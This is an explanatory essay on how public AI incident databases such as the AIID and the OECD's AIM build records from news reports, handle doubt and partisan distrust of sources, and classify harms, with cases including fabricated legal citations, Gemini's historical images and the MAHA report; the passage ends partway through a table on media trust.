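# Building AI incident records that survive partisan disputes over sources

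## What an AI incident record is

AI incident databases are public collections of cases in which AI systems have harmed people or come close to it. For each case, an editor, or in some databases a program, writes a short entry and attaches the news articles, court filings or company statements the entry is based on. People planning to build, buy or regulate a similar system can look up what went wrong before.

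The idea of an AI incident record comes from aviation, where airlines and regulators archive accidents and close calls in shared databases. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, partly credits this practice for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 (*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, 2020). He started the AI Incident Database (AIID) to give AI developers a similar archive. He also borrowed from computer security, where the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The AIID opened to the public in November 2020, and a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it.

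McGregor had product managers, corporate risk officers, engineers and researchers in mind. A risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation could search for "translate" and find the case of a user whom police arrested after software translated "good morning" as "attack them". The audience has since widened. In October 2026 three US federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents with advanced AI agents, and Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, expects such reports to serve standards bodies, insurers, courts and policymakers. Campaigners also use the entries, and McGregor noted early on that having a page to link to helps users persuade others that a company must act. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists public relations managers among its current users, so people on both sides of a complaint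 care how an editor words the entry.

Four public databases matter most here. Editors write the entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) by hand. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 source documents there. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) gathers news automatically and sorts it with language models, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) covers controversies as well as harms, and its editors review cases submitted by the public. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AIID's incidents by type of risk and severity, as Simon Mylius described on the AIID's blog in 2025. The AIID and AIAAIC draw mainly on news and trade media,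 according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The other two depend on the press at least as much, so anyone who distrusts the press has a reason to distrust all four databases.

### From event to count

An event is what happened. A report is one source document about it, such as an article, a court filing or a company statement. A record is the database's entry for the event, which an editor or a program builds from one or more reports. A count is a tally of records. Each step from event to count loses or adds information.

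The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1558* is a useful example because nobody disputes it. On April 9, 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion with faulty citations in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed the errors. Nine days later, Andrew Dietderich apologized to the judge in a letter on behalf of Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). He admitted that the errors included AI "hallucinations", meaning invented citations or misquoted authorities, and that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policy. He added that the citation check had also missed other errors, which seemed to come wholly or partly from manual mistakes. A schedule attached to the letter corrects 21 passages in the motion and another 21 in five related documents, where the firm believed AI had played no part. Several of the corrections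 change only a page number. Dietderich did not name the AI tool or say which of the motion's errors it had produced.

Most events of this kind never become news. Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that it held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, some 90% of them from that year. That is roughly 640 decisions in a year about one kind of error, while the AIID recorded 362 incidents of every kind for 2025. Charlotin's database counts decisions rather than events, but the gap looks too wide for that difference to explain. The AIID has three reports about Sullivan & Cromwell, from Reuters, the New York Times and the Guardian, presumably because the firm is famous.

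The reports also simplified the letter. Reuters opened its story with "inaccurate citations and other errors generated by artificial intelligence", and the Times and the Guardian likewise attributed the errors to AI in their opening sentences. None of the three openings mentions manual mistakes.

Daniel Atherton, the AIID's lead editor, restored part of the detail when he built the record. His description has the firm acknowledging that only "some errors" were hallucinations, and his editor's note links to the letter itself. He dated the record April 9, the day of the filing. He also added things. The record lists six harmed parties, among them Boies Schiller Flexner and the clients of lawyers, where Dietderich had conceded a burden on the court and the parties. Nobody had named the tool, so the field for its developer holds only a class, "Generative AI developers". The title includes the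 word "Reportedly", although the firm had admitted the errors in writing. (The AIID's own manual, which Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, brought up to date in October, gives a model title for this same filing without the word.)

AIM's entry, the OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026), gives a different date and a different account of the harm, although the filing itself is undisputed. It is dated April 21, when the news broke. A language model wrote its text, which attributes "numerous fabricated legal citations" to the AI system and describes the filing as harming the court and opposing counsel by misleading them. Dietderich did not concede any such harm, and opposing counsel caught the errors.

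Each record counts as one incident, however serious the harm. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, gives the AIID's total for 2025 as 362, up from 233 in 2024. Incident 1558 will add as much to the 2026 figure as a fatal crash would. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud partly on the strength of a discriminatory algorithm, is also a single AIID record, though Paeth and colleagues point out that an editor could treat the harm to each family as its own incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the "variant", a repeat of a known incident with the same system, causes and kind of harm. Editors group variants under the first case, so they don't add to the total.

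The number of contributors also affects how many incidents a database records. The AIID credits Atherton alone with 902 new incidents, and the next named contributor with 93. AIM, which doesn't depend on contributors, reached 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. That is more than the AIID recorded in all of 2025. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AIID's totals for past years keep changing. A rising count therefore reflects more coverage and more editing as well as more harm. *A pragmatic classification framework* argues that people report so few AI harms that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm. That is a fair defense of the totals, but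 it doesn't show that any single disputed record is accurate.

### Five claims in one record

A claim is a single statement inside a record that can be true or false by itself. Even a two-sentence record usually contains five of them, and the Sullivan & Cromwell record supports them unevenly:

1. Something happened. The firm filed a defective motion, and the court's docket settles the matter.
2. An AI system was involved. Dietderich admitted this without naming the system.
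3. The AI system contributed to the harm. It produced some of the errors, but the letter leaves open which ones.
4. The harm was of a certain size. Correcting the motion cost the court and the parties time. Whether the errors misled anyone is a separate matter.
5. Somebody is responsible. Dietderich accepted responsibility for failing to ensure the filing's accuracy. The tool's developer remains unknown.

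Reports of an incident vary more when people disagree about it. McGregor's example in 2020 was the AIID's incident 3, the two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners, for which the database then held 18 reports. No one doubts that the planes crashed or that 346 people died, but people disagreed about how much technology and human factors were each to blame. The record has strong evidence of the crashes but weak evidence of their cause, which a nineteenth article confirming the crashes would not have strengthened.

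A careful title shows which details are established and which are only alleged. Atherton called one 2022 record "Sudden Braking by Tesla Allegedly on Self-Driving Mode Caused Multi-Car Pileup in Tunnel". He states the braking and the pile-up as fact and applies "Allegedly" only to whether the driving software was on. A hurried reader will still come away believing that self-driving software caused the pile-up, which is more than Atherton claimed.

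Causation is usually the weakest of the five because it depends on a claim about something that did not happen, namely that without the system the harm would not have occurred, or not in the same way. Paeth and colleagues warn that this may never be known, for instance when nobody kept the logs or somebody destroyed them. The AIID's definition of an AI incident allows for this uncertainty. It covers an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated", and Atherton and McGregor explain that an implicated system played an important part in the chain of events. It need not be the only cause, and the word carries no finding of legal fault. Readers who treat a record as a verdict attribute a stronger claim to the editors than they made.

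The claims about the event, the AI system's involvement and its causal contribution also depend on one another, because a system cannot have contributed to an event that never happened or in which it had no role. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that an event happened, 90% sure that an AI system was involved if it did, and 50% sure that the system contributed if it was involved. The probability that the system contributed is then 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 45%. This reader is almost certain that the event happened but thinks it slightly more likely than not that the system did not contribute.

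### What one report is worth

Statisticians measure the weight of a piece of evidence with the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by the ratio:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a particular AI system was in use on the day of an accident. A newspaper then reports that it was. The reader thinks such a story would appear in 80% of cases where the system was in use and in 20% of cases where it was not. The report therefore multiplies the reader's odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which makes them 4 to 4, a probability of 50%.

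Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 accidents like this one, the system was in use in 20 and not in the other 80. The story appears in 16 of the 20 and 16 of the 80. Someone who has seen the story knows only that the accident is one of those 32, and the claim is true in half of them.

A ratio of 1 means that the story was just as likely to appear whether or not the claim is true, so it should not change anyone's mind about the claim. Each claim in a story has its own ratio. A newspaper is very unlikely to report a plane crash that did not happen, so its article has a very large ratio for the claim that the plane crashed. The same article may have a ratio close to 1 for the cause of the crash, if the reporter would have repeated the manufacturer's or the pilots' union's account whether or not it was true.

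The same calculation can account for distrust of a source. A second reader also starts from odds of 1 to 4 but thinks the newspaper would have blamed the AI company whatever the facts, so for this reader the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%. Both readers calculate correctly but disagree about the newspaper. An editor who repeats the article's conclusion in a record sides with the first reader, perhaps without noticing.

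In the Sullivan & Cromwell case the disagreement hardly matters, because a reader who distrusts all three news organizations can read Dietderich's letter. Other records have no comparable document for readers to check. One AIID entry covers whether YouTube's recommendations steered election-fraud videos toward people who already doubted the result of the vote. The hardest case so far is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during the 2026 war. On subjects like these, many readers judge a source by its politics. What should a database record when readers reject its sources for political reasons?

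McGregor at first chose to write very little. He deliberately left the incidents of 2020 without titles, partly because descriptions change as people learn more, and partly because he doubted that the companies and nonprofits behind the project could agree on any. Reports from every side were grouped under one number, and readers could draw their own conclusions. The AIID has since added titles and descriptions, which make it far easier to use but also give critics specific wording to dispute. When critics reject a source, an editor can remove it, remove the claim that relies on it, or keep both and mark how well supported each claim is. Removing sources or claims gives the most distrustful readers control of the record. If the editor keeps everything unmarked, those readers have to take the editor's word about a source they have already rejected.

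## How existing databases turn reports into records

The AIID's editors have chosen, at least in principle, to keep disputed sources and mark their doubts. Atherton and McGregor begin their guide (version 2, October 1, 2026) with the rule that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not "independently adjudicate every factual claim". Editors should make that difference clear in their wording while still stating plainly whatever the sources establish. When an entry begins "X reportedly did Y", the AIID is therefore asserting only that a report about Y exists.

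The rule suits a small team that cannot subpoena logs or inspect a crash site. The editors still have to decide which allegations get a record, so the rule doesn't make them neutral. An allegation that a company denies gets a numbered page and is listed alongside cases that courts have decided.

### What the AIID asks of a source

An editor first saves the source as a report, with its own title, author, date and full text. The editor then writes a new incident record or adds to an existing one, after answering five questions. Did a specific event occur? Does the source establish that some AI system was involved, even if nobody knows which one? Was that system probably necessary for the harm to happen much as it did? Was there real harm, or a credible near miss? Is the evidence adequate?

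"Adequate" means that at least one source supports the essential event and that the editor can express the remaining doubt without speculating. The AI Incident Database (AIID) bases its record of a senior Australian lawyer who apologized to a judge for AI-generated quotations and case judgments in a murder case on a single Associated Press story. One source is a low threshold, but it seems enough for an apology made to a court. A variant, meaning a repeat of a known incident, needs no report from outside the AIID.

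A higher minimum would shut out harms that only one local newspaper covered, and two articles with the same origin would satisfy it anyway. Atherton and McGregor put more effort into choosing the first source well. They call it the baseline report, and it need not be the earliest article. They prefer, in this order:

1. a public primary document, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company disclosure;
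2. an independent report with clear sourcing and a stable address;
3. a specialist or local source with facts that nobody else has;
4. a firsthand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it.

When several reports are of similar quality, editors choose the earliest one without a paywall. This matters in a dispute because a hostile reader who can't open an article can't check it.

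Editors then ask whether the source establishes AI involvement, harm and the date, whether it will remain available, and whether it is independent. Atherton and McGregor warn that a primary document can be authoritative about what an institution did and still protect that institution from blame. Journalists are more independent but may depend on partial access or anonymous sources. Atherton and McGregor think the strongest record often combines both kinds of source. The AI Incident Database's record of the Canadian case *Ko v. Li*, for example, includes the court's decision and press reports about it.

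None of these questions concerns an outlet's politics. To judge whether a source is "independent", editors consider whether it is the developer, the deployer, a harmed party, a regulator, an opposing party or a journalist. Conservative and liberal newspapers both fall under "journalist", so the guide has no way to represent the objection partisans make most often, that an outlet is politically biased.

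Atherton and McGregor treat political bias as a weakness of editors. They list confirmation bias among five common errors and describe it as accepting weak allegations because they fit what the editor already believes about a company, political actor, country or technology. They advise editors to ask what evidence would change the classification and to look for contrary reporting. This is good advice, but someone who suspects the AIID of bias can't tell from a record whether the editor searched for contrary reports and found none or never searched.

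### How the wording carries the doubt

The guide ties the wording of a title to the state of the evidence:

| State of the evidence | Wording that editors should use |
|---|---|
| A source's allegation or a pending lawsuit | "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
| A company or institution admits the event | State what it admitted directly, but stay cautious about disputed causes or harm |
| A court or regulator finds a violation | State the finding directly and name the body where useful |
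| A settlement without an admission | Keep calling the wrongdoing alleged |
| People dispute whether AI made the material | Attribute the judgment to someone |

Recent titles in the AI Incident Database follow this scheme fairly closely. In one title, defense counsel for the insurer State Farm "Acknowledged" that AI-assisted filings contained invented authorities. In another, about a London housing case, five citations were only "Suspected of Being AI-Generated". When a federal appeals court found that ChatGPT had produced false citations in a brief against Frontier Airlines, the editors stated it as a finding, without "reportedly". They were more careful with a report by the accounting firm KPMG. The description attributes the criticism to GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, which reported that only five of 45 citations accurately matched their sources. It also notes that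 the extent of AI involvement remains unconfirmed. Because the criticism is attributed, a reader who thinks GPTZero has something to gain can discount it.

In their guide, Atherton and McGregor ask editors to keep outlet names out of titles, and usually out of descriptions, so that an entry still makes sense once the news has passed. A reader who sees "reportedly" then learns that somebody reported the claim, but not who. Even the guide's model title for disputed material, "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated", leaves out who identified it. Readers can open the attached reports, but someone who sees only the title can't tell whether the claim came from a court reporter or a campaign website.

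"Reportedly" also covers very different degrees of doubt. According to the AI Incident Database, two lawyers for Mike Lindell, the pillow manufacturer known for claiming that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election, "reportedly used generative AI" to draft a brief with nearly 30 defective or fabricated citations. The judge fined them $3,000 each and blamed either improper use of AI or gross carelessness. The fine alone doesn't show that AI wrote the brief, so that claim needs separate support. In another title, California immigration attorneys were "Reportedly Sanctioned" over "Probable Hallucinations". Anyone can check the sanction in the court's records, so the real doubt is about the hallucinations, which the title calls "Probable".

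When later reporting undermines a record, editors should pause or revise it. Atherton and McGregor give the examples of a forged forensic report and a contested finding that a video is a deepfake. Editors should not keep a confident claim about AI merely because an early source made it. If nobody can still support the claim that an AI system was involved, they may reclassify or remove the record. They should correct errors openly and add a note explaining any change to what the incident covers.

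### How AIM builds an entry

AIM has no editor who could apply rules like these to each entry. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a program that has run daily in its present form since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into clusters, which it calls events. AIM takes the clusters tagged with AI concepts such as facial recognition or self-driving cars.
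2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each cluster and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. An incident involves actual harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to harm.
3. The same models label every article in the cluster from its text. If the articles' most common label differs from the cluster's, the cluster takes the articles' label.
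4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in fields such as harm type, severity and country. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the program picks by each outlet's rank in its own country.
5. The program finds the ten existing entries whose summaries most resemble the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any belong together.

The program examines about 1,000 clusters a day. The OECD says in one place that this yields around 10 incidents or hazards a day, and in another that it yields 30.

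Articles can join a cluster for up to four days after the event. The OECD chose this window to catch the peak of coverage and warns that the program will probably treat later articles as a separate event. Corrections, court rulings and official inquiries often take longer than that. Even if the fifth step links a late article to the right entry, the summary does not change, because the model writes it when the entry first appears.

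Step 5 can also combine separate incidents into one entry. The OECD's *US Lawyers Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2025) covers lawyers in California and New Jersey whom different courts had punished over separate filings. AIID editors would normally give each filing its own record. Readers of the merged entry can't tell which articles support which case.

The OECD describes AIM's sources as reputable international outlets, but the ranking behind the summaries is meant to balance popularity with fair geographical coverage. Popularity does not measure accuracy, and partisans disagree about which outlets are reputable. The OECD states that it "does not independently verify" the articles' contents, and each entry carries a notice that the entry does not represent the OECD's official views.

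One advantage of AIM over the AIID is that each entry includes a machine-written explanation of why the event counts as an incident or hazard, so critics can see the reasoning and dispute it. AIID editors explain their reasoning only in optional notes, which their guide asks them to use sparingly.

The OECD has published accuracy figures only for the older system that the language models replaced. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, 89% of the sentences that the older system flagged described an AI incident, and it found 90% of the sentences that described one. It chose the right type of harm, out of seven, in only 57% of cases. These tests compared the program's labels with labels on example sentences, so a program that flagged a newspaper's invented story about a robot accident would have been marked correct.

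### Why a majority of articles is not corroboration

The vote in AIM's third step decides only a cluster's category. It doesn't check the facts, even though several articles have to support the label. The OECD illustrates the rule with a cluster of three articles that the program first labels an incident. If two of the articles are classified as hazards, the cluster becomes a hazard. Suppose those two appeared on the first morning, before anyone knew of an injury, and the third reporter found the injured person. The cluster would be labeled a hazard even though the article with the most information described an injury.

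The vote also doesn't account for where the articles got their facts. In May 2025 several outlets covered a judge's decision to sanction law firms over a brief with invented citations. In the OECD's *Law Firms Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Fake Citations in Brief* (2025), the model labels the articles one by one, and its note on an Android Headlines story treats the judge's sanction as confirmation of the harm. Every other outlet covering the decision relies on the same judge, so ten such articles are ten reports of one ruling. This doesn't weaken the entry, because the ruling is strong evidence, but the program would find the same agreement if ten articles repeated one anonymous official.

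AIM counts three votes whether three newspapers each found the facts for themselves or the second and third merely copied the first, but the two cases should affect a reader differently. The reader in the earlier example starts at odds of 1 to 4 and gives a newspaper's report a likelihood ratio of 4. If all three newspapers found the facts for themselves, the reader multiplies by 4 three times and reaches odds of 64 to 4, or about 94%. If two merely copied the first, the reader multiplies by 4 once and reaches 50%.

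GPT-4o also processes all the articles, so if it mistakes "accused of using AI" for "used AI" in one, it will probably make the same mistake in the next. A newer model might make fewer of these errors than one from 2024, but articles copied from one another would still not be independent sources.

### AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

AIAAIC depends on people, as the AIID does, but its public rules are less detailed. The front sheet of its repository describes it as an independent, open, public interest initiative but sets no minimum number of sources and no standard of proof. AIAAIC gives critics a contact address for questions, suggestions or complaints. It also records controversies, which exist once enough people object to a system, so an editor can document one accurately without showing that the system did what its critics allege. Such an entry does not by itself establish harm.

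The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's incidents by severity of harm, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, general domain of risk, and more detailed subdomain. It adds no sources of its own. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the results have appeared in *Time* and in the 2026 World Disasters Report. A disputed claim in an AIID report can therefore affect a severity score and then a magazine chart, where readers won't see any "allegedly" that an editor added to the original record.

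### How often careful readers agree

Part of the difficulty lies in the incidents themselves. Paeth and colleagues reviewed the AIID's records, along with two schemes that analysts had applied to some of them, and found four recurring problems. Some harms have no clear beginning or end, some repeat endlessly with the same system, and others are spread over a whole society and hard to see in any one person. Finally, some facts, including what caused a harm, may never be known. They argue that this last problem would remain even if the law required companies to report incidents.

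The first scheme, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts harms into tangible ones, such as injury or financial loss, and intangible ones, such as discrimination. It covered 214 incidents at the time. Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because annotators' cultures and experiences differ. Annotators also found it inherently hard to tell whether an intangible harm had happened or only might have. Many politically charged records concern intangible harms, such as damage to public debate, so an editor can be careful with the facts and still face an argument about whether anyone was harmed.

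The second scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), covered 188 incidents and focused on their technical causes. Its annotators mark each judgment as "known" or "potential", copy the relevant passage from a report and write down their reasons. A later annotator with better evidence can then upgrade or downgrade one judgment without changing the others. Paeth and colleagues conceded in 2024 that the AIID's core editing method did not explicitly address uncertainty in this way. The new guide's wording rules partly fill this gap, but they apply to a whole title or description rather than to individual judgments, as the GMF labels do.

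Neither scheme's annotators left an agreement figure in that paper, but MIT has since measured one. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified the same ten AIID incidents separately, using only the attached reports. MIT scored their agreement on severity and on EU risk level with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the reviewers' disagreement with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

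kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers' agreement was 0.56 on EU risk level and only 0.31 on severity of harm, so their disagreement on severity was 69% as large as random scoring would have produced. They had the same reports and instructions, and were not asked to judge whether the reports were true.

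The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on joint answers. MIT tested eight language models against those answers. With the original instructions, several matched or beat the level of human agreement on severity, cause and domain, but four did worse than chance on EU risk level. After MIT rewrote the instructions for that scheme, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five schemes. It also gave the same answer in repeated runs about 94% of the time, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model.

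These results are encouraging for automation but weaker than they look. MIT improved the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the final test, and it acknowledges that the sample is small. The comparison also favors the models, because a joint answer smooths out each reviewer's quirks and should be easier to match than another individual's answer. And a model can exceed 0.31 without being good at judging severity. An accused company that objects to its severity score has a fair point, whatever its motives, because two qualified people might well have scored the case differently.

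### A false citation of unknown origin

A Nebraska case from December 2026 showed how an accurate summary can still become a wrong record. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), an article from the news service newswire.nz, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith* on December 4 and found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and she had not checked them properly. She could not explain how they got there but told the court that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. The court struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine where the citations came from.

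Axis Intelligence, which runs a public tracker of language model failures, listed the case among 48 documented incidents. The entry correctly reported the lawyer's denial but named generative AI in the column for the AI system.

This broke the tracker's rules, which exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. Axis screens documents with a text-matching rule and a model that must supply an exact quotation, and editors can also add cases by hand. Newswire.nz could not find out how this case was added, and Axis did not reply. Requiring a quotation would not have helped anyway, because a quotation only proves that certain words appear in a document, and a search for "generative artificial intelligence" finds denials of its use as easily as admissions.

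The denial doesn't prove that AI was absent either. In March 2026 the same court had considered a divorce appeal by the Omaha attorney Greg Lake and called his brief "potentially AI-generated", according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026). Lake denied using AI, although 57 of the brief's 63 citations had errors, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026). The legal website Divorce.law, relying on the Omaha television station WOWT, reports that he later admitted in an affidavit that he drafted the brief with an AI tool. Lawyers have reason to deny using AI whether or not they used it, so a denial has a likelihood ratio not far below 1 and should only slightly lower the reader's estimate that AI was used.

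Databases differ in how they fill the AI system field when no tool is identified. Legal AI Governance's tracker entry for *Prososki v. Regan*, Lake's case, lists "AI (unspecified...)" and adds that his side denied using AI and the opposing side asserted it. The wording is clumsy, but it shows readers who claims what. For decisions that name no tool, Charlotin's column uses values such as "Unidentified" and "Implied". These are easier to search and count but don't show who made the inference.

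Under the AIID's rules, *State v. Smith* would be a marginal case. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to check that a source calls the material AI-generated and doesn't merely suspect it, which would seem to keep the case out. But the London housing record, which has only "Suspected" in its title, shows that editors sometimes admit such cases. There is a reasonable argument for admitting them, since language models are known to invent citations and a database that waits for proof will miss many real cases. The claim about AI is then an inference, though, and naming "generative AI" in a column breaks the guide's rule that editors must attribute their own inferences or leave them out.

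### The four databases compared

| | Minimum sources | Who judges | How doubt appears | How a record changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | One adequate source; none from outside for a variant | Human editors | Wording such as "allegedly", and optional notes | Editors revise, reclassify or remove it, and should explain major changes |
| AIM | A news cluster, with no test of independence | Language models, with a vote among articles | A general disclaimer; the labels separate actual from possible harm | New articles for four days; the summary stays as first written |
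| AIAAIC | None on its front sheet | Human editors, who review public submissions | No wording rule on its front sheet | Critics can write to the editors |
| MIT tracker | Those of the AIID | A language model | One category per scheme, without a confidence level | MIT reruns the model on all AIID reports |

The databases differ most in the column on doubt. AIM uses "hazard" for something that could plausibly lead to harm, not for an incident that nobody has confirmed. A crash that one side calls a hoax doesn't become a hazard because people dispute it, so AIM has no label for such a case.

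The AIID is clearly better at correcting records, because a person can read a complaint, reopen the sources and change one word. But the outcome depends on that person's judgment, which partisan critics may distrust as much as they distrust the press. AIM does not consider complaints about bias, and its daily run could publish an entry on a disputed strike or election before the first correction appears.

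All four databases attach sources to a whole incident, so a reader who rejects one newspaper can't easily see which claims in the record depend on it. The GMF annotators came closest to solving this by recording a passage and a written reason for each judgment. The passage alone may not be enough, since the Axis entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but still named generative AI without giving a reason that readers could check.

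## What partisans dispute when they dispute a source

Someone who calls a news story biased may still accept most of the facts in it. The complaint can be about whether the event happened, whether an AI system was involved, who is to blame, or whether the event deserves a record. Documents and witnesses can usually show that an event happened and that an AI system played a part. Blame depends partly on evidence and partly on what people think a company or a government owes the public. Readers can also differ on how much harm justifies a record, so two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether the event belongs in a database.

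An editor who mistakes one complaint for another will answer it badly. For example, more proof that an event happened won't persuade a critic who thinks it was too trivial to record. Two American controversies illustrate this, one in which conservatives led the criticism and one in which Democrats did.

### Google Gemini's historical images

In February 2024 users of Google's Gemini chatbot posted pictures it had made of Black Vikings, female popes and racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, conceded in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that some of the images were "inaccurate or even offensive". He gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for prompts where a range made no sense, and the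 model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. He denied that Google had intended either result. Elon Musk had accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to the Indian newspaper Eastern Mirror (2024).

Google therefore conceded that the event happened, that the AI system played a role and that the company was partly to blame. It denied only the intent, which its angriest critics cared about most.

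The AI Incident Database's *Incident 645* has 35 reports on the Gemini pictures, from outlets as far apart as the Guardian and Fox News. They agree that Gemini made the pictures, though the New York Post's headline called the tool "absurdly woke". Atherton, who edited the record, noted that the main effect seemed to be on Google's reputation, and the record's title names that harm. The field for harmed parties lists only the general public. Neither the title nor that field includes the complaint that Gemini treated white people unfairly. Readers who think the pictures hurt nobody may question why they are in the same database as fatal crashes. The database's guide accepts reputational injury as harm, so the record is defensible, but creating it was a judgment call by Atherton.

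The language models behind AIM gave conflicting answers about whether articles in the same entry reported an incident. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Faces Backlash Over Political and Racial Bias* (2024) lists seven articles. The model labeled five of them incidents and two "complementary information", meaning news about AI that reports no new incident or hazard. One of those two was an Italian Wired story, in which the model found no harm serious enough to qualify. Two of the five "incident" articles have the same headline because a conservative site repeated a Fox Business story. Another, from the conservative site Townhall, concerns a different and far more contested allegation, that Google used AI to influence elections. The model classified this as a harm that was happening or had already happened. AIM's entry about chatbot pictures therefore includes an allegation that Google's apology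 did not address.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

On May 22, 2025, a commission under US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. released a report on childhood illness with more than 500 citations. A week later, *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, an article from the news site NOTUS, identified seven sources that did not seem to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told NOTUS that she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety listed under her name, and the lung specialist Harold Farber denied writing one on asthma drugs.

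Even sympathetic reporters disagreed about the count. In the PolitiFact article *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, Tuquero (2025) counted four nonexistent papers and three other citations that misrepresented real ones. Critics could easily have attacked an editor who wrote "seven fake studies," while "several" would have been defensible on either count.

The administration admitted errors. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt called them "formatting issues", and a department spokeswoman, Emily Hilliard, called them "minor citation and formatting errors". Neither label fits a citation to a study that does not exist, but officials did remove the seven references NOTUS had questioned. They did not say whether AI had been used. Leavitt said she "can't speak to that", according to the trade site Food Ingredients First, and Hilliard did not answer when a reporter asked where the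 references came from, according to The New York Times' *White House Health Report Included Fake Citations* (2025). No official in these accounts denied that someone had used AI.

Critics inferred that somebody had used generative AI. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded a website that tracks retracted research, told the Times that the errors were typical of generative AI but that he did not know whether the government had used it. The web addresses in some citations were better evidence, because they contained "oaicite", a string that ChatGPT users had reported in the chatbot's output. In a letter to Kennedy, Stephen Lynch (2025), a Democratic congressman, cited the string as evidence of AI use.

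The string "oaicite" is stronger evidence that citations came from ChatGPT than the invented studies are, because its likelihood ratio is higher. Suppose the string appears in only 2% of reports whose citations came from ChatGPT, but in one of every 100,000 reports whose citations did not. The ratio is then 0.02 / 0.00001 = 2,000. These numbers are made up, but the string would be strong evidence on any plausible figures, because people have almost no reason to type it themselves. The nonexistent papers have a smaller ratio because a careless or dishonest person can also invent a study.

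Officials and critics thus disagreed about different things in the two cases:

| Dispute | Gemini images | Health report |
|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Google conceded it | Officials conceded errors but called them minor |
| Was AI involved? | Google conceded it | Officials neither admitted nor denied it |
| Who is to blame? | Google blamed its tuning and denied intent; Musk alleged ideology | Officials did not explain where the references came from |
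| Does it deserve a record? | Google thought it worth an apology | Hilliard told the media to "focus on what matters" |

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1084* doesn't quite follow this pattern. Its title refers to "Reportedly Erroneous" citations, although the health department had conceded the errors and, under the AIID's guide, editors should state admitted events directly. The title does not mention AI, whose involvement was the real uncertainty. The record does name ChatGPT as the alleged system and the department as its alleged deployer. It also lists the department among the harmed parties, so the accused organization appears as a victim of its own mistake, as in the title about Google's reputation. Critics on either side could find that evasive.

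### How much each party trusts the news

All three reports attached to Incident 1084 come from the national press: the New York Times, the Washington Post and The Verge. Recent surveys indicate roughly how many readers would object.

| September 2026 survey | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup: "great deal" or "fair amount" of trust in the mass media | 50% | 22% |
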